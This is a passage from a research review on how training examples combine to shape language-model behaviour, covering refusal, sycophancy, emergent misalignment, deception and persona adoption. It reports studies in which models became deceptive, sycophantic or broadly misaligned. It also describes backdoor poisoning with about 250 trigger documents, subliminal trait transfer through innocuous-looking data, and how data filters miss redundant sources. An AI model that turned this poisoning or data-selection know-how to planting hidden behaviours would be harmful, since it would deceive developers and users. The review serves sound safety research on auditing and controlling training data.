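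Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found no such advantage from targeted removal. They used influence functions to choose the 2.5 percent of OLMo2-7B's fine-tuning data estimated to support refusal most. Removing those examples lowered the average safety score on five tests with harmful prompts from 80.5 percent to 79.2 percent, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 77.2 percent. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they give no sign that a small group of examples sustains refusal.

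Luo and colleagues then kept the selected requests and replaced the replies with clear refusals. The average score rose to 84.9 percent, compared with 79.7 percent when they rewrote randomly chosen examples. Rewriting the replies in the selected examples could therefore change the model's behavior, even though deleting those examples did little. Deletion may have had little effect because other refusals made up for the deleted ones, or because the influence scores were poor estimates of the effect of deletion. Luo and colleagues also removed a smaller share of the data than Rosser and Lee did, which may help explain why their results differ.

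Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. This happened during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies with one marked as better. Many of the pairs that the probe ranked highest marked a harmful reply as better than a refusal. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced harmful replies by 63 percent. The experiment also included random removal as a control.

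If every pair had contributed equally to a sum, removing 8 percent of them would have reduced the effect by about 8 percent. The behavior was therefore spread very unevenly across the pairs, but 30,000 pairs is still a large number, and more than a third of the harmful replies remained. The result is much better evidence of how many examples were responsible than of how their effects combine.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, is spread more widely across the training data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. Preference training raised this rate from 12 to 32 percent, although none of the preference pairs openly showed the behavior. Using the same kind of probe to remove as many as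 60,000 of the about 260,000 pairs had little effect.

### When a few unsafe examples are enough

A much smaller group of examples can matter when it teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) added about 120 refusals and 65 unsafe replies to 41,573 ordinary conversations. They ranked all the examples by how closely their gradients matched those of known unsafe examples, removed the top 100, and retrained the model. The table shows the share of 20 harmful test prompts that received an unsafe reply.

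| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 0% | 70% |
| With refusals and unsafe replies added | 50% | 100% |
| After removing 100 examples by attribution | 5% | 15% |
| After removing 100 examples chosen by the classifier Llama Guard | 50% | 30% |

Pan and colleagues did not compare this with random removal. A random 100 examples would contain only 0.16 unsafe replies on average, so removing them should have had almost no systematic effect. The comparison would still have helped measure how much results vary between training runs, especially with only 20 test prompts.

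For Llama-3-8B, attribution and Llama Guard each found 57 of the unsafe replies, but the result after retraining was 5 percent with attribution and 50 percent with Llama Guard. If the unsafe replies had equal and additive effects, and the other removed examples had none, the two results should have been similar. Llama Guard may have missed unusually influential unsafe replies or removed useful refusals by mistake. Random variation between runs could also explain part of the gap.

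The Gemma results show that effects on the unsafe rate can't all be additive. The rate was 70 percent with ordinary conversations alone. It was 55 points lower with the filtered dataset, which still contained most of the refusals, and restoring the removed examples raised it by 85 points. If these effects were additive, adding the same examples to the ordinary conversations without the refusals would raise the rate from 70 to 155 percent. The 100 percent ceiling alone may explain this, so it doesn't show whether the effects interact in log-odds.

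The advantage of attribution also depends on the data. With a different set of 97 unsafe replies, removing the top 100 examples lowered Llama-3-8B's unsafe rate only from 93 to 87 percent. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that removing the top 30 examples by attribution improved safety more than removing 30 chosen by a classifier, but only when the unsafe examples were all similar.

### What later fine-tuning shows

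A small amount of later fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) suggests that formulaic refusals are easy to learn and easy to overwrite. The effect of refusal data therefore depends on what the model trains on afterward. But the ease of weakening refusals does not show that the model learned them from only a few examples, because a behavior that took thousands of examples to learn can still be easy to change.

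*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a single safety example can restore refusals in a model that has lost much of the effect of its earlier safety training. The models in the dose-response experiments usually needed hundreds of demonstrations to learn to refuse reliably, so the single example probably works by reactivating something the earlier training left in the model.

If so, the example and the earlier data are complementary, which is evidence of interaction. To test this, researchers would have to give the same example to a model without earlier safety training, using the same procedure. If the example changed the log-odds just as much, the earlier data would not be needed to explain its effect.

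### Why a single direction does not mean few examples

Refusal seems to have a fairly simple internal mechanism. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* traces it to one direction in a model's activations, meaning one pattern of change in the numbers inside the network. Moving the activations along this direction can induce or suppress refusals. We can't infer from this simplicity that only a few training examples created the mechanism.

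Even if a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, the behavior may have come from many examples, because many examples can change a model in the same direction. Suppose the log-odds of refusal depend only on how far the activations lie along that direction. A thousand demonstrations that each move the log-odds by 0.001 have the same total effect as one demonstration that moves them by 1. The finished model has the same mechanism in both cases, so we can't determine from its activations how many examples produced that mechanism.

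The representation may also form before the model learns to refuse. Habibi and colleagues note that models can represent content as harmful without reliably refusing it. If so, a few hundred demonstrations might be enough to connect the representation to a refusal, while the representation itself depends on a vast number of earlier documents. Counting only the fine-tuning examples would then miss most of the data that the refusals depend on.

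Later work also complicates the claim that there is only one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies sets of refusal directions with up to five dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for 11 kinds of refusal. These directions share a common core, but their cosine similarity is typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

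These corrections don't show how many examples refusals come from either, since a single example can change activations in several directions at once. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving the activations a distance of 1 along one also moves them 0.5 along the other. This overlap might help explain why training on political refusals also affected responses to unrelated harmless requests.

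## Do deception and broad misalignment depend on combinations of data?

Researchers have retrained models on altered data more often to study broad misalignment than to study refusal. Most of these experiments measure how often a model gives harmful, hostile or power-seeking answers to a fixed list of questions.

Deception has had less attention, and no published study seems to have measured it after retraining a model on many random subsets of its data. The closest study is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), in which models trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive in other situations, although they scored zero on the main misalignment test. Training on data about something else can therefore increase deception, but comparing models before and after training can't show how the examples combined to produce that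 increase.

### Flawed code and its stated purpose

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues reproduced this effect and also got it by training on wrong answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not cause it.

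*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a control from the original work. When the requests explained that the flawed code was for educational purposes, the model did not become broadly misaligned, so the effect of the code depended on the stated reason for writing it.

This is an interaction within each example. If the training unit is a request together with its answer, flawed code with an educational purpose and flawed code without one are different units. An additive model can therefore assign the first a contribution of zero and the second a positive one. To find an interaction between units, researchers would have to leave the 6,000 examples unchanged and put the explanation in separate documents. If those documents had little effect alone but canceled the effect of the code, no sum of fixed contributions could describe the result.

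A document's form can matter in the same way as its stated purpose. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated features linked to misalignment in four models. They found stories about villainous characters, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did. An additive model could again describe this by giving the two versions of a document different contributions.

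### Mixtures of good and bad data

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad data while keeping the total at 6,000 examples. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the answers were wrong. With insecure code, it appeared only at 75 percent, and even then it was mild. Below those levels, the misalignment score was zero or close to it.

An additive rule in log-odds would produce the same threshold-like shape as these curves. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer are −8 with no bad data and rise by 2 for each quarter of the dataset that is bad. The misalignment rate is then 0.03 percent with no bad data, 0.2 percent at one quarter, 1.8 percent at one half, 12 percent at three quarters and 50 percent when all the data is bad. A test with a few dozen questions would find almost no misalignment until more than half the data was bad, even though every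 bad example had the same effect on the log-odds.

GPT-4o's activations support this reading. One feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters, and strengthening it makes the model misaligned. Its activation rose substantially when only 5 percent of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The bad examples were apparently changing the model before they visibly affected its answers.

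*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason not to draw strong conclusions from a bend in the rate. The researchers fine-tuned five models on harmful advice about one subject, varying the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings. They then compared the rate of unsafe answers on that subject with the rate on other subjects. The relationship between the two rates was close to linear after a probit transform, which, like log-odds, stretches differences near 0 and 1. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, a straight line explained 97 percent of the variation.

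A straight line of this kind can make broad misalignment seem to appear suddenly. If the line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −1, the unsafe rate on the other subject rises from 0.2 to 16 percent as the rate on the training subject rises from 1 to 50 percent. It then rises from 16 to 81 percent as the rate on the training subject rises from 50 to 99 percent.

But the line relates one behavior to another, not behavior to data. The points would still fall on one line if the examples interacted to produce a single internal tendency that drove both rates. The fit is also less exact for new models. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted unsafe answers for a model left out of the fit, the predictions explained a median of 67 percent of the variation.

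Some reported jumps may not be real. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that, in attempts to reproduce emergent misalignment, the behavior was very sensitive to minor properties of the data. In one case, response length largely explained the misalignment. The experiments showed no repeatable internal transition that predicted when misalignment would begin.

The mixture curves also cannot separate the effect of adding bad examples from the effect of removing good ones, because the total is fixed and each added bad example replaces a good one. Training on varying amounts of bad data alone would isolate the effect of adding bad examples.

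### Good data mixed in, and good data afterward

One comparison in Wang and colleagues' results rules out a simple sum of the examples' effects. After training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, they continued training it on secure code, and about 120 examples brought its misalignment score down to 0.1 percent. But a model trained on a mixture of 4,500 insecure examples and 1,500 secure ones was still mildly misaligned.

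Suppose each insecure example raised some underlying score by *b* and each secure example lowered it by *g*. The first model would score 6,000*b* − 120*g* and the second 4,500*b* − 1,500*g*. The first score is larger for any positive *b* and *g*, so the first model should have been more misaligned. Changing the scale can't fix this prediction, because it gets the order of the models wrong.

The difference is that the 120 examples came last. An additive model might still work if the inclusion vector had separate entries for early and late examples, and the late ones contributed much more. Correct health advice had nearly the same effect as secure code, leaving a score of 0.5 percent, so the change the late examples made was not specific to programming.

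Data from earlier stages also matters. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences, in tasks that each had two valid answers. They labeled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", trained the model to give the aligned answer everywhere, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to a single task in a single domain. For a hard task, the misalignment spread further if the original training data had contained more misaligned examples. This suggests that the original and fine-tuning data are complementary, but they measured the spread in rates, and the S-shaped curve could produce some of the same pattern.

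They also fine-tuned ordinary language models on 12 combinations of subject and task, such as medical advice or financial summaries. Misalignment carried over more strongly to requests for the same task than to requests about the same subject. An example of bad medical advice therefore contributes more to some misaligned behaviors than to others. This is compatible with additivity, since each behavior can be a different sum of the examples' contributions.

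### Removing the most influential examples

Paulo and colleagues ran the most informative removal experiment so far. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and used influence functions to estimate how much each example contributed to misaligned answers on 44 questions. Then they removed parts of the data and retrained, using 12 random seeds for each version.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
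|---|---|
| Original model, no bad advice | under 5% |
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| A random fifth removed | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth removed | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth removed | almost 55% |
| A random twentieth only | slightly above 45% |
| The best-scoring twentieth only | up to 60% |
| The worst-scoring twentieth only | about 20% |

The scores are clearly informative, because removing examples by score changed the misalignment rate and removing them at random did not. The middle of the ranking was informative too. When Paulo and colleagues sorted the data into tenths and trained on each tenth separately, the misalignment rate generally rose with predicted influence. They note that their method cannot reveal interactions between examples, but the retraining results are evidence about interactions even without the scores.

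The full dataset raises the log-odds from below −2.9 to about −0.2, a total of at least 2.7. If the examples' effects added in log-odds, a random fifth would account for a fifth of that increase, so removing it should lower the rate from 45 percent to 32 percent or less. The rate barely moved. Similarly, a random twentieth of the data should produce a rate of no more than about 6 percent, but the actual rate was slightly higher than with all the data. The examples are therefore highly redundant, and a ceiling at 100 percent can't explain the results because the rates are near the middle of the scale.

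The effects on each question could still be additive if they differ between questions. The rates are averages over 44 questions, and the models gave misaligned answers more readily to questions about safety and harm than to questions about their own views. The average would be flat if a twentieth of the data were enough to make the answers to some questions almost always misaligned, and even the whole dataset did not change the answers to the others. Results for individual questions would show whether this happened.

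The least influential examples are even harder to explain as a sum of separate contributions. Training on them alone makes the model more misaligned than it was originally, but so does removing them from the full dataset. Their contribution would have to be positive in the first case and negative in the second. As with XOR, no change of scale can make these effects additive, unless the examples raise misalignment on some questions and lower it on others.

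An average fits these results better than a sum. If a fine-tuned model ends up about as misaligned as its average training example, then training on a random sample gives the same result as training on the whole dataset, removing mild examples makes the model more misaligned, and training on mild examples alone makes it mildly misaligned. An average isn't additive, because each example's effect depends on the other examples.

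The sizes of these effects fit an additive account only roughly. Training on the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points below that of a random tenth. If the least influential fifth gave an equally low rate, leaving it out would raise the average for the remaining data by 0.2 × 20/0.8, or 5 points. The measured rise was almost 10 points.

*Concept Influence*, an earlier attribution study, used mixtures in which half the examples were harmless. Training Qwen2.5-7B on only the 10 to 20 percent of examples with the highest attribution scores made it substantially more "evil", as rated by a judge model, than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, the "evil" score was near 1 percent after training on the full mixture and about ten times higher after training on the selected examples. A sum of the examples' contributions can explain this result if the harmless examples contribute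 negatively, and an average can explain it too.

Influence also depends on the model. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from different seeds of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for career and educational advice. A list of the worst examples for one model may therefore not identify the worst examples for another, whether or not the effects add.

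### The number of examples or their percentage?

Doubling a dataset without changing its composition doubles the change in the log-odds if effects add, but makes no difference if the model's behavior depends on the average. Studies of data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants examples in a training set, have found both kinds of result.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training text that were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase. Whether this worked depended on the number of planted documents, not their percentage of the training text. In every size of model, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times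 as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, found the opposite when the planted examples gave a model a general fondness for a person, country or religion. A dataset with 2,000 planted examples and 3,000 clean ones worked just as well as one with 4,000 planted and 6,000 clean. If the effects were additive, the larger dataset would have raised the log-odds by twice as much.

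A reader's comment on that work suggests how both findings can be true. Ordinary text never contains the rare trigger, so training on it does not push the model to unlearn the response. But a general attitude affects many kinds of answers, and every clean example pushes those answers back toward normal.

A simple formula captures this idea. Let *w*_i be how strongly example *i* pushes toward the behavior, and let *r*_i be 1 if the example has any bearing on it and 0 if not. The strength of the behavior is then

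Σ *w*_i*z*_i / (*m* + Σ *r*_i*z*_i),

where *m* represents the original model's resistance to change. With *m* = 100 and *w*_i = 1 for planted examples, Draganov and colleagues' two datasets give 0.392 and 0.396, almost the same. For a rare trigger, only the planted documents have *r*_i = 1, so 250 of them give 0.71 however much other text there is, and 100 give 0.5.

No study has fitted this formula, and it ignores the order of the data, but it shows how one process could look additive in some experiments and interactive in others. When there are few relevant examples compared with *m*, the denominator hardly changes, so their effects are nearly additive. When they greatly outnumber *m*, the outcome is close to an average, and each example has less effect as more are added.

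Part of *m* may reflect the number of training steps. Paulo and colleagues found that 1 percent of the bad advice, or 59 examples, caused little misalignment in a single pass. Repeating the most influential 1 percent until the model had trained for the usual number of steps recovered most of the effect. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn a planted response, because packing more of the documents into each update made them less effective.

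### Traits carried by unrelated data

The examples so far at least contain something bad. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, no single example seems related to the behavior. A "teacher" model told to love owls writes lists of random-looking numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers becomes much more likely to name the owl when asked for its favorite animal.

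Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain this as the sum of many tiny effects. Their starting point is that a language model's log probabilities are approximately linear. If *s* is the model's standing instruction, *p* a prompt and *r* a response, then

log Pr(*r* | *p*, *s*) ≈ φ(*s*) · ψ(*p*, *r*),

where φ and ψ turn text into vectors with roughly 10,000 entries. The vector φ(*s*) − φ(∅), where ∅ means no instruction, is the direction in which the instruction pushes the model. A training example supports the trait if its vector ψ points even slightly in that direction.

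Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes on the same work, set out what this implies for fine-tuning:

1. Training raises the total log probability of the examples, which is approximately φ(∅) · Σψ_i.
2. If the vectors ψ stay fixed, training can raise this total only by moving φ(∅), and the direction of the move depends on the sum Σψ_i.
3. The model therefore shifts toward the trait if the sum of the examples points that way, even if no single example points there strongly.

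To get exact additivity, we can assume that φ(∅) moves by η Σψ_i for some constant η. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, such as "owl" and "dolphin", then changes by

Σ η ψ_i · (ψ_owl − ψ_dolphin).

This is one fixed contribution for each training example, so the account predicts additivity on a logarithmic scale.

A rough calculation shows why tiny effects are enough. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have a correlation of about 0.01, positive or negative. Over 10,000 random examples, most correlations cancel, leaving a total of around 1. If someone picks 10,000 examples with only positive correlations, the total is about 80.

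Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the idea by selecting data from an ordinary preference dataset. They scored each pair of responses by how much an instruction, such as one to answer in Spanish, raised a model's preference for the better-rated response. Then they fine-tuned other models on the highest-scoring pairs, without the instruction. These models began answering in Spanish, although the selected data contained no Spanish. The same method produced fondness for particular animals and a power-hungry persona. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that data selected this way made several models more sycophantic or misaligned than a random selection from the same dataset did.

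These experiments are good evidence that many weak examples can together produce a strong effect, but weaker evidence that the effects add exactly. Selecting examples by fixed scores will work whenever the additive part of the outcome is large enough, even if the examples also interact. A stronger test would be to train on many random subsets and check whether the sum of the scores predicts the log-odds for each. The assumption of fixed contributions must also eventually fail, because training changes the model less on examples it already predicts well, so later examples of the same kind would add less than earlier ones.

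*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) similarly assumes that every dataset from the same teacher pushes the student's parameters in one shared direction, and that the task-specific parts of the parameter changes are unrelated. Averaging the changes from many datasets then cancels the task-specific parts and leaves approximately the trait. Here too, additivity is an assumption of the model that the experiments did not measure.

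The size of the contributions depends on how the student trains. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) studies LoRA, a common method that trains a small adapter instead of the whole model. In its experiments, traits transferred most strongly with adapters of intermediate size and did not transfer when all the model's parameters could change. If this result holds, the same list of numbers might contribute nothing under one training procedure and contribute positively under another.

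### Harmless facts that describe one person

The leading candidate for a high-order interaction is a December 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model on biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, and it took on his persona and views, although no single fact was harmful or identified him. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) write in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that the facts are innocuous individually and that a signal emerges only as they accumulate.

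*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, reports an experiment that put increasing numbers of such facts about Hitler in Llama 3.3 70B's prompt, instead of training on them. The share of answers in which the model identified as Hitler followed an S-shaped curve and reached 50 percent at about six facts. MATS, an AI safety research program, describes a larger experiment with nine personas and 13 models, where the halfway point came after 3 to 10 facts. Harmful personas led to misaligned answers at rates of up to 80 percent, while harmless ones caused almost no misalignment.

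The persona could come from many separate pieces of evidence. By Bayes' rule, each independent fact multiplies the odds that the text is about a particular person by a fixed factor, and so adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. If the odds start at one in a million and each fact multiplies them by 10, the probability is 0.1 percent after three facts, 9 percent after five, 50 percent after six and 91 percent after seven. The probability appears to rise suddenly even though the facts are additive in log-odds. Radmard provides some support for this explanation by showing that a series of yes-or-no answers to nonsense questions in the prompt is enough to convey a persona, although each answer holds only one bit of information.

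Alternatively, the persona might require a combination of facts. Suppose the facts fall into four kinds, such as childhood, work, tastes and health, and the model adopts the persona only when it has at least one of each. If each fact is equally likely to be of any kind, the chance of having all four kinds is zero with three facts, 9 percent with four, 51 percent with seven and 78 percent with ten. This rule also gives an S-shaped curve when averaged over random selections of facts, so we can't distinguish the two explanations by plotting adoption against the number of facts alone.

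Some cases fall in between, because real facts are rarely independent. If one fact gives someone's birthplace, a second fact giving the country is redundant. Other facts are complementary. Suppose one in ten people has a certain trait and one in ten has another, but only one in a thousand has both. If the target has both, each trait alone multiplies the odds by about 10, but the two together multiply them by about 1,000 instead of the 100 expected if the traits were independent, so the traits interact even in log-odds.

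Retraining on subsets of the facts could separate these explanations:

1. Choose 12 facts that together produce the persona. They have 4,096 possible subsets.
2. Fine-tune a model on each of about 300 random subsets, with several seeds. Replace each missing fact with a neutral one about some other person, so that the amount of training stays the same.
3. Ask each model who it is, and record the log-odds that it answers with the target's name.
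4. Fit a linear datamodel, which has 13 coefficients, and one that adds all 66 pairs, and compare their predictions on new subsets.

The table gives the share of the variance that a perfectly estimated linear datamodel would explain under three rules. In the first, each fact multiplies the odds by 10, and the odds are even with six facts. In the other two, the rate jumps from 1 to 99 percent when the condition is met.

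| Rule | Measured in rates | Measured in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact is independent evidence | 85% | 100% |
| Any six facts are enough | 64% | 64% |
| Six particular facts are all needed | 10% | 10% |

If the facts acted as independent evidence, an additive model would fit perfectly in log-odds, which would distinguish this case from the others. If the behavior required six particular facts, the additive model would leave most of the variance unexplained on either scale. Adding terms for pairs of facts would raise the explained share from 10 percent to about 33 percent, and combinations of three or more facts would account for the rest.

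The outcome measured should be whether the model adopts the persona, rather than how often it gives harmful answers. If a model that has fully adopted a persona gives harmful answers 80 percent of the time, the harmful rate levels off at 80 percent, and so do its log-odds at the corresponding value. Extra facts would then look redundant even if each one still added the same amount of evidence for the persona.

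## What does each answer mean for controlling values through data?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 documents, and the share of test conversations in which it deceives users rises from about 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. In log-odds, this is an increase from about −7 to −3. The developer wants to undo the increase by changing the documents, and the best way depends on how the documents' effects combined to produce it.

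### When the effects add

In the easiest case, 20 documents each add 0.2 to the log-odds and the rest add nothing. The developer can train models on random halves of the documents and score each document by comparing the models that were trained on it with those that were not. Deleting the 20 highest-scoring documents and retraining then solves the problem. If the log-odds vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2,000 training runs give each score a standard error of 0.03, which is small enough to rank the 20 documents at or near the top.

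Retraining also checks the scores, which predict that deleting 10 of the 20 documents will lower the rate to 0.7 percent and deleting all 20 will lower it to 0.1 percent. If the actual drop is much larger or smaller, either the scores are wrong or the documents interact.

Deletion is far less useful if all 10,000 documents contribute equally, at 0.0004 each. Deleting 100 of them lowers the rate only from 4.7 to 4.6 percent. Deleting half of them lowers it to 0.7 percent, but the model also loses half of whatever else it learned from the documents. Scoring individual documents is impractical too, because estimating such small contributions would take about 100 million training runs.

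The developer doesn't need those scores. Additive effects also add up within groups, so each of ten 1,000-document sources would raise the log-odds by about 0.4, which is large enough to measure. The developer can then change the mixture. If each new document that shows honest behavior lowers the log-odds by 0.002, adding 2,000 of them cancels the whole increase.

### When documents work together or replace one another

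Suppose a model learns to deceive only if its training set contains two particular documents. One explains how to tell when a user can't check an answer, and the other praises confident answers regardless of the evidence. A reviewer who judges each document separately has no reason to reject either.

Retraining works much better here than reading the documents, because the model stops deceiving if either document is missing. The developer can remove half of the documents and retrain. If deception disappears, the removed half contains a necessary document, and if not, the remaining half does. Repeating the test within the half that contains it narrows 10,000 documents down to one in about 14 training runs. But removing that document stops the deception only while its content stays missing, and later fine-tuning or a user's prompt could supply it.

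A behavior with redundant sources is easy to install and hard to remove. If any one of 20 documents can teach the model to deceive, adding one installs the behavior, but deleting 19 doesn't remove it. The developer can run the same search in reverse, by adding documents to an empty training set, but each search finds only one source, so finding all 20 would take roughly 300 runs.

A filter that recognizes relevant documents takes fewer resources, but it will miss some. The table shows results for filters with a 50 or 95 percent chance of catching each of the 20 relevant documents.

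| How the 20 documents combine | Filter catches 50 percent | Filter catches 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Each adds 0.2 to the log-odds | Deception rate falls to about 0.7% | Deception rate falls to about 0.1% |
| The model needs all 20 | One-in-a-million chance that deception remains | Almost no chance that it remains |
| The model needs at least 11 | 41% chance that deception remains | Almost no chance that it remains |
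| Any one is enough | Deception almost certainly remains | 64% chance that it remains |

Under the last rule, the filter would have to catch 99.7 percent of relevant documents to have a 95 percent chance of success. Behaviors that need more exposure are much easier to filter out. In the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents were enough to teach a model a response and 100 were not, so a filter that caught 150 of the 250 would probably have kept the model from learning it.

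### When no pattern connects the training sets

A behavior is hardest to control through data when it depends on the whole combination of documents in no regular way. A document's score is then an average of effects that differ in size and direction, so deleting the documents with the highest scores could have any result.

Training on some combinations of document groups doesn't help predict the results of training on others. Suppose the developer sorts the documents into 24 groups and only one of the 16,777,216 combinations gives an honest model. Finding it would take about 8 million training runs on average, and each additional group would double that number.

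Even with a complete description of the interactions, choosing training examples may still be hard. Finding the best set of a given size is intractable even for an estimate with only individual and pairwise terms, so Heo and colleagues add examples one at a time.

Real behaviors are probably not this irregular. If they were, removing a few random documents would often change the rate of deception as much as drawing a new training set would. The developer can check this by training on pairs of nearly identical sets, as in the noise-stability method of Saunshi and colleagues. A behavior can have high-order interactions without being this irregular. Heidari and colleagues prove that joint requirements and redundant sources can both have compact formulas.

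As a fallback, the developer can select models instead of documents. If one in ten random halves of the data gives an honest model, training a separate model on each of 22 random halves gives a 90 percent chance of getting at least one honest model. This requires no understanding of the data, but it does require a test that reliably detects deception.

### Why selection defeats an accurate datamodel

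A datamodel can predict the results of training on random subsets almost perfectly and still fail on the subset a developer selects. Tests on random subsets measure average error, but the developer chooses the subset with the best predicted result from a very large number of candidates. For example, there are about 10⁸⁶⁰ ways to delete 500 of 10,000 documents.

As with deleted groups, a small average error hardly limits the error on any one subset. With 24 groups and *p* = 1/2, a mean squared error of 0.01 allows a squared error of about 168,000 on a single subset.

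Selection also favors subsets with large prediction errors, and this problem grows with the number of subsets the developer compares.

For example, suppose that 20 of the documents describe someone who plans a lie and then decides against it. Each makes deception slightly more likely because it contains a plan, but any one of them is enough for the model to learn to reject such plans. If all 20 are missing, the log-odds of deception rise by 5. About one in a million random halves of the documents lacks all 20, so this rise adds only 0.00002 to the mean squared error of a datamodel that omits it.

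The datamodel would give each of these documents a small positive score, which is correct for almost every training set. If a developer deleted the 500 highest-scoring documents, all 20 might be among them, and the rate of deception would then rise from 5 to nearly 90 percent.

The developer therefore has to retrain on the selected subset and measure deception with questions not used in the scoring. If the prediction was wrong, the developer can add the new result to the next fit, which corrects the datamodel in the region being searched. In practice, choosing the highest-scoring examples for Llama has given worse results than choosing at random.

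### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Removing a whole category of text avoids the search through subsets. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used this approach to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on that biology.

Their filter first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 percent of the main training text and 9.4 percent of the higher-quality text used at the end. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the higher-quality text, and they removed only 5.0 percent of that text. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

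When the filtered models had to evaluate each possible answer separately, they scored no better than chance on questions about the dangerous subjects. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

The filtering also held up against later training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 24,000 documents about the removed subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing methods, which developers apply after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the removed knowledge.

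These results are evidence against a strict OR rule, in which one document is enough to teach a fact. A filter applied to hundreds of millions of documents surely misses some, and the fine-tuning then supplied thousands more. Learning seems to have required much more exposure than that, which would explain why an imperfect filter worked.

The filtered models could still use the facts when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous text prevented this, but no defense they tried withstood such passages combined with fine-tuning.

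Adding documents with false information about the dangerous subjects often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because the documents made the models more familiar with biology in general. A document's effect may therefore be quite different from what its content suggests.

### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Pretraining* that removing text affects a model's tendencies less than adding text does. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. One filter removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents, including most discussion of AI and fiction about hostile machines. In other versions, they added artificial documents about AI systems that behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text.

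In the test, each model had to choose, as an AI, between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 situations involving deception, power-seeking and similar risks. The added documents covered the situations in the article-based questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The researchers wrote none for the textbook-based questions.

The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any chat training.

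| Training text | Article questions | Log-odds | Textbook questions | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | −0.21 | 39.6% | −0.42 |
| AI text removed | 30.9% | −0.80 | 21.7% | −1.28 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | −2.29 | 5.9% | −2.77 |
| Both changes | 4.2% | −3.13 | 4.0% | −3.18 |

This design matches the two-document example, with whole categories in place of documents. Tice and colleagues conclude that filtering adds little once the new documents are present. On the article questions, filtering lowers the rate by 14 percentage points without those documents and by 5 points with them, so the two changes look redundant when measured in rates.

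In log-odds, the effect of filtering is at least as large with the documents (0.84) as without them (0.59). The interaction is −0.25 for the article questions and +0.45 for the textbook questions, each with a standard error of roughly 0.3. As far as this experiment can show, the two changes are therefore approximately additive in log-odds. The standard errors reflect only differences between prompts, because the researchers trained only one model per version.

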